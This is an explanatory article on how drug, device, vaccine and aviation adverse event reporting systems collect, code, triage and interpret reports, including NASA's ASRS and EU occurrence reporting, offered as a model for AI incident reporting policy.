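# Adverse event reporting systems in aviation and medicine as templates for AI incident analysis

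## What adverse event reporting systems are

An adverse event reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong with a product or an operation already in use, so that a regulator can notice dangers that testing missed. Pilots write to NASA about runways they nearly landed on by mistake. Doctors, patients and drug companies write to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about people who fell ill after taking a medicine. The NASA programme began in 1976, according to NASA's page on the *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Most rich countries now run similar systems for drugs, vaccines, medical devices and aircraft.

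Testing is not enough to find rare harms. Suppose a drug injures the liver of one patient in 10,000. A clinical trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Once a million people take the drug, about a hundred of them will suffer the injury, scattered among doctors who mostly see one case or none. No single doctor can tell that anything unusual is going on, but a central file of their reports might reveal the pattern.

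### One report, from the form to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman starts a new migraine tablet, and nine days later her skin turns yellow. Her doctor orders blood tests, finds liver injury, stops the tablet and fills in a form for the FDA. Reporting from the point of care is voluntary in the United States, according to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting System (AERS)* entry in the federal data catalogue. The doctor also telephones the manufacturer, which must report the case to the FDA.

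Staff at the regulator first check that the form identifies a patient, a reporter, a drug and an event. They also triage it, or sort it by urgency, and move it ahead of reports of mild headaches because liver injury can kill. A coder then turns the doctor's free-text narrative into standard terms, so that "went yellow" and "jaundiced" end up under the same heading. The FDA takes these terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Someone also has to notice that the doctor's form and the manufacturer's describe the same woman. This often fails, and the FDA warns that its public data contain many duplicates.

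An analyst then judges whether the tablet caused the injury in this one patient, a step known as causality assessment. Nine days is a plausible delay, and the woman recovered after she stopped the tablet. But she had also been taking large doses of paracetamol for her headaches, and paracetamol can injure the liver too. The analyst can therefore rate the link as little more than "possible".

The doctor's report joins a database that software searches for statistical patterns. If liver injury makes up 1% of all reports but 6% of the reports on this tablet, reviewers should investigate the difference, which analysts call disproportionality. They read the narratives in the reports, set aside patients with another obvious cause, and consult trial data or hospital records, where they can count everyone who took the tablet and not only those who fell ill. The regulator, which by then has perhaps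 forty such reports, decides whether to do nothing, keep watching, add a warning to the label, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

Aviation follows much the same order, though different bodies may handle different steps. NASA's analysts read and code pilots' reports and send them to authorities who can investigate, but according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the analysts do not verify what the reports contain.

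### The vocabulary

An adverse event is harm or malfunction observed after the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A man who has a stroke the day after a vaccination has had an adverse event, even if he would have had the stroke without the vaccine. Regulators define the term this loosely because people who waited for proof would rarely report anything. A report therefore proves little by itself. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* guidance states that filing one is not evidence that the device caused the event.

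A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) uses a small cockpit fire to illustrate aviation's version of this distinction. The fire is an "incident" if the crew put it out quickly and an "accident" if it burns them while they put it out. The same fault may have started the fire in both cases, so an airline can learn from an incident without waiting for an accident. Similarly, US law requires medical device manufacturers to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, according to the FDA.

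A spontaneous report is one that a person sends because they noticed something, not because a study was collecting data. A mandatory report is one the law requires. A single case can involve both. In the invented example, the doctor told the manufacturer spontaneously, and the manufacturer then had to tell the FDA. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also distinguishes citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists or watchdog groups file the reports.

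A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and an event and is strong enough to justify an investigation. It is weaker than a finding. The FDA posts potential signals from its drug database every quarter in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals*. In a 2008 factsheet, the FDA explained that listing a drug meant the agency had begun an analysis to find out whether there was a safety problem.

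### Why a count is not a rate

Reporting databases do not contain the number of people who take each drug, which is the denominator needed to calculate a rate, so report counts alone cannot show which drug has the higher rate of reports. Suppose a database holds 200 reports of fainting on drug A and 50 on drug B. If two million people take A and 100,000 take B, then B has the higher rate, with five reports per 10,000 users compared with one for A. Visitors to the FDA's public dashboard must accept a disclaimer that the data alone cannot establish event rates, track changes in them or compare products (reproduced by the law firm Reed Smith in *FDA Launching Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System*).

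In 2021 the device maker Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) says that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change, and has received at least 100 reports since. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replies that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Worse software could explain the increase, but so could many more operations or surgeons becoming more willing to report. Nobody can tell which from the counts without knowing the number of operations in each period, though an increase this large is a good reason to investigate.

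The number of reports can be a misleading count of events, because some events are reported more than once and device makers can bundle many events into one summary report. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found 6,308 summary reports to the FDA covering 159,503 events, or about 25 each. In 423 of these reports, the manufacturer had wrongly entered "1" as the number of events, which left 11,902 events out of the count.

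### Events that nobody reports, and reports that publicity brings in

Dividing reports by the number of users still does not give the true rate of harm, because most harm goes unreported. The standard estimate comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies looked intensively for drug reactions in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had reached a spontaneous reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

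Mild reactions such as rashes and upset stomachs, which a busy doctor has little reason to write up, probably account for some of the missing 94%, but serious reactions often go unreported too. In the general-practice studies that made the comparison, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious or severe ones. In most of the hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions as well. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian example involving 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of them, about 27 in six years, were reported to the national monitoring programme.

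Published estimates of underreporting vary too much to give a reliable event count for a particular drug. If 60 reports have come in and 94% of events go unreported, there were about 1,000 events. At 82%, the same 60 reports imply about 330 events, and at 98% they imply 3,000. This ninefold range comes from within the middle half of the published estimates, and an analyst can't tell from the 60 reports which rate applies to the drug. A better method is to measure underreporting for the product in question. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did so for two kinds of eye drops. It compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active surveillance study found per 10,000 daily doses used.

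*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier review that tied under-reporting strongly to what health professionals know and believe about reporting. Fear of punishment is another obvious deterrent, which NASA tries to remove by keeping reporters' identities confidential.

The opposite distortion is stimulated reporting, a surge of reports that occurs because people have heard that a product may be dangerous. Suppose a drug causes 100 cases of some reaction every month and doctors report 6 of them. A newspaper runs a story, and the next month doctors report 30. Reports have risen fivefold, but the drug is just as dangerous as before. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a guide for device makers (Chen, 2026), lists media attention, FDA safety notices and lawsuits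 among the causes of such surges. A regulator's warning can produce a rise in reports that then seems to confirm the warning, so analysts need to know when the news broke and what the reports looked like before then.

A fall in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a voluntary reporting programme for charter operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests milder weather, lighter traffic and better safety as explanations, but acknowledges that fewer people may have been reporting.

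### The main systems

The FDA is merging seven databases, which together processed about six million reports a year, into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), launched in March 2026. The drug database, FAERS, moved first, and the FDA now labels its page AEMS, "formerly" FAERS. AEMS also displays data from the vaccine system, VAERS, which the FDA still manages jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The device database, MAUDE, was due to move by the end of May. Chen wrote in June that it had, but in October UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* still described the agency as moving to AEMS. The duty to report did not change, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

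| System | Who must report | Who may report | Who runs it | Yearly volume | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (US aviation) | Nobody | Anyone; mostly pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics | NASA, for the Federal Aviation Administration | 106,087 in 2023 | Searchable database of coded reports without names |
| EU occurrence reporting (aviation) | Pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff, and their organisations | Anyone else in aviation | National authorities; the EU's aviation safety agency manages the central repository | Hundreds of thousands | Aggregate statistics; access to reports is restricted |
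| FAERS, now in AEMS (US drugs) | Manufacturers | Health professionals, patients | FDA | Over 2 million | Dashboard with daily updates |
| MAUDE, moving to AEMS (US devices) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Health professionals, patients, carers | FDA | Over 2 million | Searchable individual reports |
| VAERS (US vaccines) | Manufacturers; health professionals for listed events | Anyone | CDC and FDA | Tens of thousands before 2020, far more during COVID-19 vaccination | Downloadable data without names |
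| EudraVigilance (EU drugs) | Companies, national regulators | Patients and health professionals, through a company or national regulator | European Medicines Agency | Over 1 million | Summary counts and limited case listings |
| VigiBase (worldwide, drugs and vaccines) | No individual; member countries forward their reports | Patients and health professionals, through national centres | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO | Millions | Summary counts |

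The volumes for VAERS, VigiBase and the two European systems are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The 2023 figure for ASRS comes from NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Intake has risen since then, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 when the programme began. Drug reports to the FDA have also increased, from about 400,000 a year in the 2008 factsheet to over two million. We can't tell from either increase whether flying or medicine became more dangerous, or whether people now report a larger share of what they see.

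### Why AI policy turned to these systems

The argument for borrowing these systems for AI is that testing before release does not find everything, as in the case of the liver injury. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that many risks of advanced general-purpose models depend on context and may appear only after deployment. McGregor had already modelled a public AI Incident Database on aviation's in 2020, but cautioned that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while AI failures can happen anywhere. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended a government-run system in which AI developers must report and users may. Such a system would let a regulator learn of harms without having listed them all in advance.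 Yet the report also advises starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried the useful reports in noise. To reconcile these aims, it proposes reviewing submissions often, widening the criteria as unexpected harms turn up, and passing reports to agencies that already have authority in the field concerned. Bommasani and colleagues expect under-reporting here too, even where the law compels reports. They also warn that reading the reports takes money and staff, since the estimated cost of the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reports runs to billions of dollars over ten years. Later in 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to report incidents.

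## How NASA screens pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The plane was 44 miles out when a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain took this to mean he could immediately descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles short of the airport, and all 92 people aboard died.

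The pilots and the controller each thought the other was responsible for keeping the plane clear of the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, described the misunderstanding in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The captain believed that a controller would give him an altitude limit if he needed one, while the controller expected the pilots to follow the minimum altitudes on their chart. During the descent, the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one stretch of the route, discussed it with his crew and decided that the clearance still allowed 1,800 feet.

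Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They realised afterwards how low they had been and reported it to an anonymous safety programme that United had started that January. United contacted Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff at the Dulles tower, and understood that controllers would now wait until planes were about 30 miles out before clearing them. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, so it decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. United warned its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

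NASA describes this as a failure to share information, and it was, but people also failed to act on information they already had. The Air Force and TWA had told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. According to the NTSB, one contributing cause of the crash was the FAA's slowness to resolve a confusion it had known about for several years. United's check was also weak, because pilots who study a chart at a desk may read it better than a crew descending through cloud in turbulence.

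### Why the reports go to NASA

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA first tried to solve this problem alone. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), anyone could write to an FAA study group about a hazard. If one person reported a violation within five days, the FAA would waive discipline against everyone involved, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. The waiver was generous, but pilots had to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, and the FAA could promise anonymity only as far as the law allowed.

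The pilots' association AOPA reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA signed an agreement with NASA in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it employed researchers who studied human error in the cockpit. The FAA still pays for most of the work, but NASA pays for the director, which Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, describes as protecting the system's independence. NASA also bars analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The professional staff are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots.

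### From the stamp to the database

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a report from a private pilot who was flying up the California coast. He called the controllers at least four times and got no answer, so he descended to pass beneath the outer ring of Monterey's controlled airspace. Then he turned to stay close to land and strayed half a mile into the airspace's core. He noticed, turned round and was out in about a minute.

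A pilot fills in a form online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, has spaces for a name, telephone numbers and the date of the event. The part below has boxes for the aircraft, weather and phase of flight, and a space for the narrative. NASA stamps each report with the date and time it arrived.

Two analysts read every report, normally within three to five working days. They look first for accidents and crimes, which the system does not cover. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The analysts also look for urgent hazards, such as a faulty navigation beacon, and can issue an alert before the report is fully processed.

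For every report, the analysts record a few basic facts, including the month, the place, the type of aircraft, the kind of event and the reporter's job. Only some reports go on to full analysis. According to Connell, five kinds always do:

- near midair collisions
- aircraft under control but heading towards the ground
- loss of control
- critical equipment problems
- critical conflicts on the ground

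NASA has added whole subjects, including drones and hazardous materials, to this list when the FAA wanted to study them. Analysts decide which of the remaining reports deserve more work.

Several people, such as a captain, a first officer and a controller, often report the same event, and analysts combine their accounts into one record. According to Connell, analysts matched 28% of reports to events in 2016. Unlike a duplicate in a drug database, a second account can help. After a near collision, for example, the controller may know why the two planes converged when neither crew does.

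If a narrative is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter in what NASA calls a callback. The analyst adds what they learn to the record. Callbacks are one of the main advantages of a confidential system over an anonymous one, because analysts can't contact an anonymous reporter.

The analyst next codes the event in NASA's standard categories, and a colleague checks the coding. The record attached to NASA's *FLIGHTKEYS Program Anomalies* (2026), an alert about flight-planning software, is a typical example. Its codes show that a dispatcher noticed and reported the problem, and classify the event as a ground equipment issue and a departure from published material or policy. The record gives the date only as April 2026.

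De-identification requires judgement, because a detail that could identify the reporter may also explain the event. Hooey (2021) describes it in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* as manual work that depends on context. NASA left Monterey in the private pilot's narrative, presumably because the lesson concerned that coast. NASA replaced the airports' names with "ZZZ" in another narrative from the same newsletter, about a small plane that came close to a Boeing 747.

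Finally, NASA sends the identification strip back to the reporter as a receipt, keeps no copy, and destroys the original report. The coded version enters a public database. After that, NASA cannot tell anyone who filed the report. The drawback is that nobody can go back to the reporter with a new question, even if ten similar reports arrive the following year.

### Reports, analysts and money

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 48% of them, flight attendants sent 17%, and private and other general aviation pilots sent 16%. Controllers sent 432 reports and mechanics sent 289. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

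NASA's briefings don't give the share of reports that receive full analysis, the annual budget or the number of analysts. In its briefing on data to the end of 2023, NASA gives the analysts' combined experience as more than 600 years. Hooey says the expert analysts have over 30 years each, so there may be only about 20 of them, plus assistants. In February 2026, NASA announced in *ASRS and Related Reporting Systems* (2026) that it would raise the ceiling on the contract for this work.

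A staff of that size would have little time to spare. June's reports averaged about 570 per working day. If two people each spent five minutes reading every report, reading alone would occupy about 12 people full time, before anyone coded a report or made a phone call. Triage is therefore unavoidable, and the public database contains only a selection of the reports, chosen partly for their seriousness and partly for their relevance to whatever the FAA was studying at the time.

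### What the reporter gains

The FAA offers reporters two separate protections. First, it will not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, perhaps from a controller, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule but will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate. This second protection is the waiver. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for it:

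- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found, in any enforcement action in the previous five years, that the person committed a violation.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they knew or should have known about it.

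If the controllers at Monterey had seen the private pilot on radar and the FAA had opened a case, he could have shown his stamped strip and kept flying. But the finding of a violation would have stayed on his record, so if he had strayed into another airport's airspace three years later, a second report would not have earned him a second waiver. The second report would still have been confidential, and the FAA could not have used it against him.

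The waiver binds only the FAA. It doesn't protect a pilot from prosecution, a lawsuit by an injured passenger, or action by an employer. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms. The 10-day limit also gives pilots good reason to file quickly, even if they aren't sure they broke a rule.

These terms are narrower than the FAA's original offer in 1975, when one person's report protected everybody involved in the violation. Each person now has to file their own report to be protected, which probably brings in more accounts of the same event. As a result, a first officer who reports and a captain who doesn't can also face different penalties for the same mistake.

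### Alerts, studies and a newsletter

ASRS cannot order changes. Its most direct tool is the alert message, which describes a hazard to an organisation that can fix it. NASA sends Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. The FLIGHTKEYS alert went to four FAA offices, the NTSB, airline associations and pilots' unions, among others. NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026.

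The number of alerts has not kept up with the number of reports. Billings, a co-developer of the system, recorded 1,464 reports and 130 alerts in its first quarter of operation in 1976, or about one alert for every 11 reports. In June 2026, NASA issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports it received that month. The counts are consistent with two explanations: later reports may mostly describe well-known hazards, or analysts may have less time to pursue each report.

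NASA also records what happens after an alert. Connell reports that it issued 2,100 alerts from 2007 to 2016 and received 887 responses:

| Response from the organisation alerted | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Acted because of the alert | 21% |
| Had started to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Started to act because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| Agreed with the alert but saw no problem | 7% |
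| Was investigating | 4% |
| Agreed on the facts but could not fix the problem | 3% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
| Had no authority over the matter | 3% |
| Received the alert for information only | 1% |

Connell counts the first six rows, 62% of the total, as positive. This count is lenient because it includes organisations that saw no problem or could not solve it. Only the first and third rows describe action that the alert caused, with about 290 responses between them, or roughly one for every seven alerts. The true figure could be higher, because some organisations may have acted without replying. NASA does not investigate a report before it passes on the warning, and 21% of responses disputed the facts.

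A 2021 NASA briefing gives three examples of what reports have led to, and some of the fixes were small and cheap. Pilots reported that the lights set into one runway were so bright that they spoiled night vision just before touchdown. The airport tested different settings with the controllers, asked pilots for their opinions and lowered the default brightness. In another case, a chart's publisher corrected an altitude from 2,000 feet to 3,000. A pilot's report of oscillating wings on a plane with add-on wingtips led the FAA to find about 40 similar incidents and begin a formal safety review.

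Government agencies can also ask NASA for a quick response, an analysis of the reports on an urgent subject that usually takes two to ten working days. NASA had completed 145 of these by the end of 2023, on subjects such as planes with similar call signs. Focused studies take longer, and NASA may ask the people who filed the reports more questions. It had published 64 studies and special papers by the end of 2023, and has been running a focused study on wake turbulence, the rough air behind a large aircraft, since 2007.

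The monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, takes its name from the telephone calls. It has printed extracts from reports since 1979 and is read over 1.5 million times a year. Most extracts offer a lesson to other pilots, but some are appeals for help. In the August 2026 issue, a controller described a small plane crossing the path of a jet on its way into Teterboro, near New York, with neither aircraft on the controller's radio frequency. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. Publishing a warning does not guarantee that anyone will fix the hazard. Reports of close calls had also accumulated before the 2025 midair collision over Washington.

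### Programmes for airline employees and companies

Many airline employees report to their employer through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee that normally includes the airline, the FAA and the employees' union reviews each report and agrees on a response, such as retraining. The FAA thus helps decide how to respond to ASAP reports, but it sees an original ASRS report only if the report concerns an accident or crime. Employees who admit a mistake through ASAP can usually avoid FAA punishment. ASAP excludes crimes, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and deliberate falsification. Pilots call these exclusions the "Big 5", and a briefing on them at the safety forum of ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, focused on alcohol (ALPA, 2025).

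Because the committee knows which airline and crew were involved, it can fix a local problem directly. But a single airline may see only one or two cases of a hazard that affects the whole industry, as United did in 1974. Airlines can send copies of their ASAP reports to NASA, which partly solves this problem.

Charter operators report to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) suggested that falling participation was the more likely reason these reports declined in early 2025, since NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports on 1,458 events for the full year. The first half had 1,072 of those reports, which leaves about 168 a month for the second half, more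 than the 146 in June, so the steady decline had stopped. The foundation sees the year as a sign of better safety, but the number of reports is a weak measure of safety. The foundation also plans to watch for "reporting fatigue".

Companies use a different program, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP). An airline that discovers it has missed a required inspection, for example, can tell the FAA before the agency finds out, stop the violation and propose a lasting fix. The FAA can then close the case without a civil penalty. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes a separate version for aircraft manufacturers.

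The company gives up much more than an ASRS reporter does, because it hands the regulator a signed account of its own violation. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can refuse the protection and shut the company down if the agency thinks the disclosure casts doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate. ASRS also excludes cases that reveal a lack of qualification, but the FAA has to learn about those cases from another source.

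### Whether ASRS made flying safer

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits ASRS with a part in several major changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other's decisions, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. It also traces the beginnings of the collision warning system in airliners to ASRS. These claims are plausible, but they come from the organisation that runs the system, and each change had other causes. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

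FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* lists the reporting system as one of several responses to the crash. The FAA also ordered airlines to fit ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when a plane is dangerously close to terrain. Controllers began to include altitude limits in the kind of clearance that had misled the TWA crew, and their radar software was changed to alert them when a plane left its expected altitude. Chart publishers made minimum altitudes clearer.

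Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground later fell from about one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. The FAA gives much of the credit to the warning systems and their successors. ASRS may have helped as well, but there is no equivalent airline network without it to compare against. Researchers could compare countries that set up similar systems at different times, such as Britain in 1982 and South Korea in 2000, but they would struggle to isolate the effect of the reports because airlines there were also buying better equipment and changing their training over the same years.

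The ASRS counts can't settle the question either. Annual reports rose from about 46,000 in 2007 to nearly 108,000 in 2019, then fell by 39% in 2020 because the pandemic grounded many flights. The total also rises when an airline starts forwarding its ASAP reports, even if there are no more incidents than before. The waiver also affects which events people report, because pilots who stray from an assigned altitude can benefit from filing, while nobody has the same incentive to report a nuisance to passengers.

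The public database distorts the picture further because it contains only the reports that NASA chose to analyse fully. In 2020, NASA launched a special form for drone operators and fully analysed every drone report. The number of drone records in the database would therefore have risen even if the number of drone incidents had stayed the same.

The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data to determine trends or how often events occur relative to one another. It adds that reporters can be wrong about basic facts. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's. The FAA does recommend using the data to find hazards that deserve further study. Billings likewise thought the system's value lay in reading the narratives carefully, which researchers now do partly with software. One accurate report of a misleading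 chart can be enough to get the chart corrected, even if no one knows how many other crews misread it.

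## How European aviation codes and scores occurrences

Reporting to NASA is voluntary, and NASA's analysts choose which reports to study in full. By contrast, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report the events on a long list, and requires their employers to analyse those events. Every record must also carry a risk score, which a national authority or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks. The regulation has applied since November 2015. It replaced a 2003 directive that required countries to collect reports but, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), had no provisions on analysing them.

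### Who must report, and by when

An occurrence is any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it. The duty to report falls on individuals: captains, air traffic controllers, ground handlers, airport safety staff, technicians who look after navigation equipment, and people who design, build or maintain aircraft. Flight attendants must report only if the captain can't and they are next in command, but they can otherwise report voluntarily.

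The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the reportable events. Crews must report some of them every time, including rejected take-offs, bird strikes and flights with a wrongly set altimeter. They must also always report a "level bust", in which a plane strays from its assigned altitude, and a resolution advisory, an instruction from the cockpit's collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. Other events, such as a crew misreading what the autopilot is doing, must be reported only if they endangered someone or could have. When reporting is unconditional, a tired pilot doesn't have to judge whether an event was serious enough to report, but many harmless events get reported too.

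Suppose two airliners nearly collide on 1 March because one crew misheard an instruction. The captain has 72 hours to tell the airline, until 4 March. The airline then has another 72 hours to tell its national authority, until 7 March. (Organisations that EASA certifies report to EASA instead.) If the airline's analysis reveals a safety risk, the airline must send the authority any preliminary results and the action it plans within 30 days of the captain's report, by 3 April. Final results are due in principle within three months of that report, by 4 June.

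The airline must also carry out the action, check whether it works and keep its staff informed. If the authority finds the response inadequate, it must make sure the airline does more. In its 2020 review, the European Commission found no evidence that organisations generally missed the 30-day deadline, though many in the industry called it too short.

Airlines, national authorities and EASA must also run voluntary reporting systems, for events that aren't on the mandatory reporting list and for people who have no duty to report. An employer has to pass on only those voluntary reports that may involve a safety risk, unless its government requires all of them.

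### Just culture

Captains must by law report near misses, even when doing so may mean describing their own mistakes. The regulation is therefore based on "just culture", a principle that protects people from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because someone reported it. In disciplinary and administrative cases, nobody may use a report against the person who filed it or the people it mentions. Employers may not penalise them for it either. These protections go further than the American waiver, which doesn't bind employers and covers only people who file their own reports. In Europe, a first officer's report can also protect the captain, but lawmakers intended captains to lose this protection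 if they had a duty to report the same event and deliberately did not.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that involves a profound failure of professional responsibility and either causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A controller who confuses two similar call signs would normally keep the protection, but a captain who knowingly takes off with a failed warning system to avoid a delay might lose it. National criminal law also takes precedence over the ban on proceedings, so whether a pilot can be prosecuted still depends on the country, and an injured passenger can sue.

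Each country must designate a body to enforce these rules and hear complaints from employees. In 2020 the European Commission found that 11 countries had not done so and opened infringement cases against them. One country then complied, but the other cases were still open when the Commission published its review. This was the most significant failure in the review, and it left employees in those countries who were punished for reporting with no designated body to hear their complaints, even though they had rights.

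### From a report to a coded record

National authorities code occurrences in software called ECCAIRS (European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems). Its categories come from ADREP, the taxonomy of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization. Because the taxonomy is shared, an analyst can search for level busts (deviations from an assigned altitude) across Europe without knowing the languages the reports are written in.

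Every record of a mandatory report must contain:

- a headline, file number and status
- the date and place
- the class of occurrence, such as accident or incident, and its category
- the type of event
- a narrative, with its language
- the risk classification

If an aircraft was involved, the coder adds details such as its model, registration, operator, call sign and phase of flight. Coders may enter "unknown" when the reporter left something out, but they should avoid this where possible and add the missing information later.

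These fields show how differently Europe and NASA approach de-identification. European authorities must keep names and addresses out of their databases, but their records still identify the airline and the aircraft, so anyone with the airline's roster could work out who was flying. The European Commission acknowledges that the circumstances alone can also identify people, especially in small organisations. NASA removes details that identify the airline or aircraft. Keeping them allows European authorities to ask the airline further questions months later, or notice that one aircraft has had the same fault four times.

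Access is therefore restricted. National authorities must copy each record to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in their own database. Regulators and accident investigators in the EU can search the repository online. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers must request specific information, and individual pilots can obtain only what relates to their own equipment, operations or field of activity. By the end of 2019, officials had received 86 requests under the regulation and refused six. The public gets yearly safety reviews with totals and trends. Outsiders can therefore do little to check the coding or the conclusions, whereas anyone can read the coded reports in NASA's database.

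Coding has long been inconsistent. In its proposal for the regulation, the European Commission (2012) complained that countries entered data differently, leaving the records incomplete and of low quality. If coders in one country file near collisions under loss of separation and those in another file them under crew error, a search for either category will miss some cases. The regulation requires organisations and authorities to check stored records against the original information, but the 2020 review found that some organisations had no formal process for this.

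In March 2022, a working group of the EU's network of safety analysts (NoA DQT WG) published the *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* for the compulsory fields. The guidance is advisory, and its stated aim of "gradual harmonization" implies that countries were still coding differently more than six years after the regulation took effect.

EASA took over the management of ECCAIRS from the Commission's research centre. Authorities used to install ECCAIRS on their own computers and update the taxonomy themselves. According to aviationreporting.eu, its replacement, ECCAIRS 2, runs on the web with one central database that keeps national data separate from the European repository. This removes inconsistencies caused by outdated local copies of the taxonomy, but two coders can still choose different categories for the same event.

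### How analysts score an occurrence

The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) rates an occurrence by the accident it could have led to. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (European Commission, 2020), the analyst identifies the worst likely accident and then judges how close the occurrence came to it.

In the invented near miss of 1 March, a controller clears a 180-seat airliner to climb to 31,000 feet. The crew hears 33,000 and reads back the wrong number, but the busy controller doesn't notice. Another airliner is crossing at 32,000 feet. The collision-avoidance systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, both crews obey, and the planes pass 600 feet apart.

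The analyst first picks the most likely type of accident from ten "key risk areas":

- airborne collision
- aircraft upset, in which a plane departs from normal flight and may crash
- collision on a runway
- excursion, in which a plane leaves the runway or another movement area
- fire, smoke or pressurisation trouble
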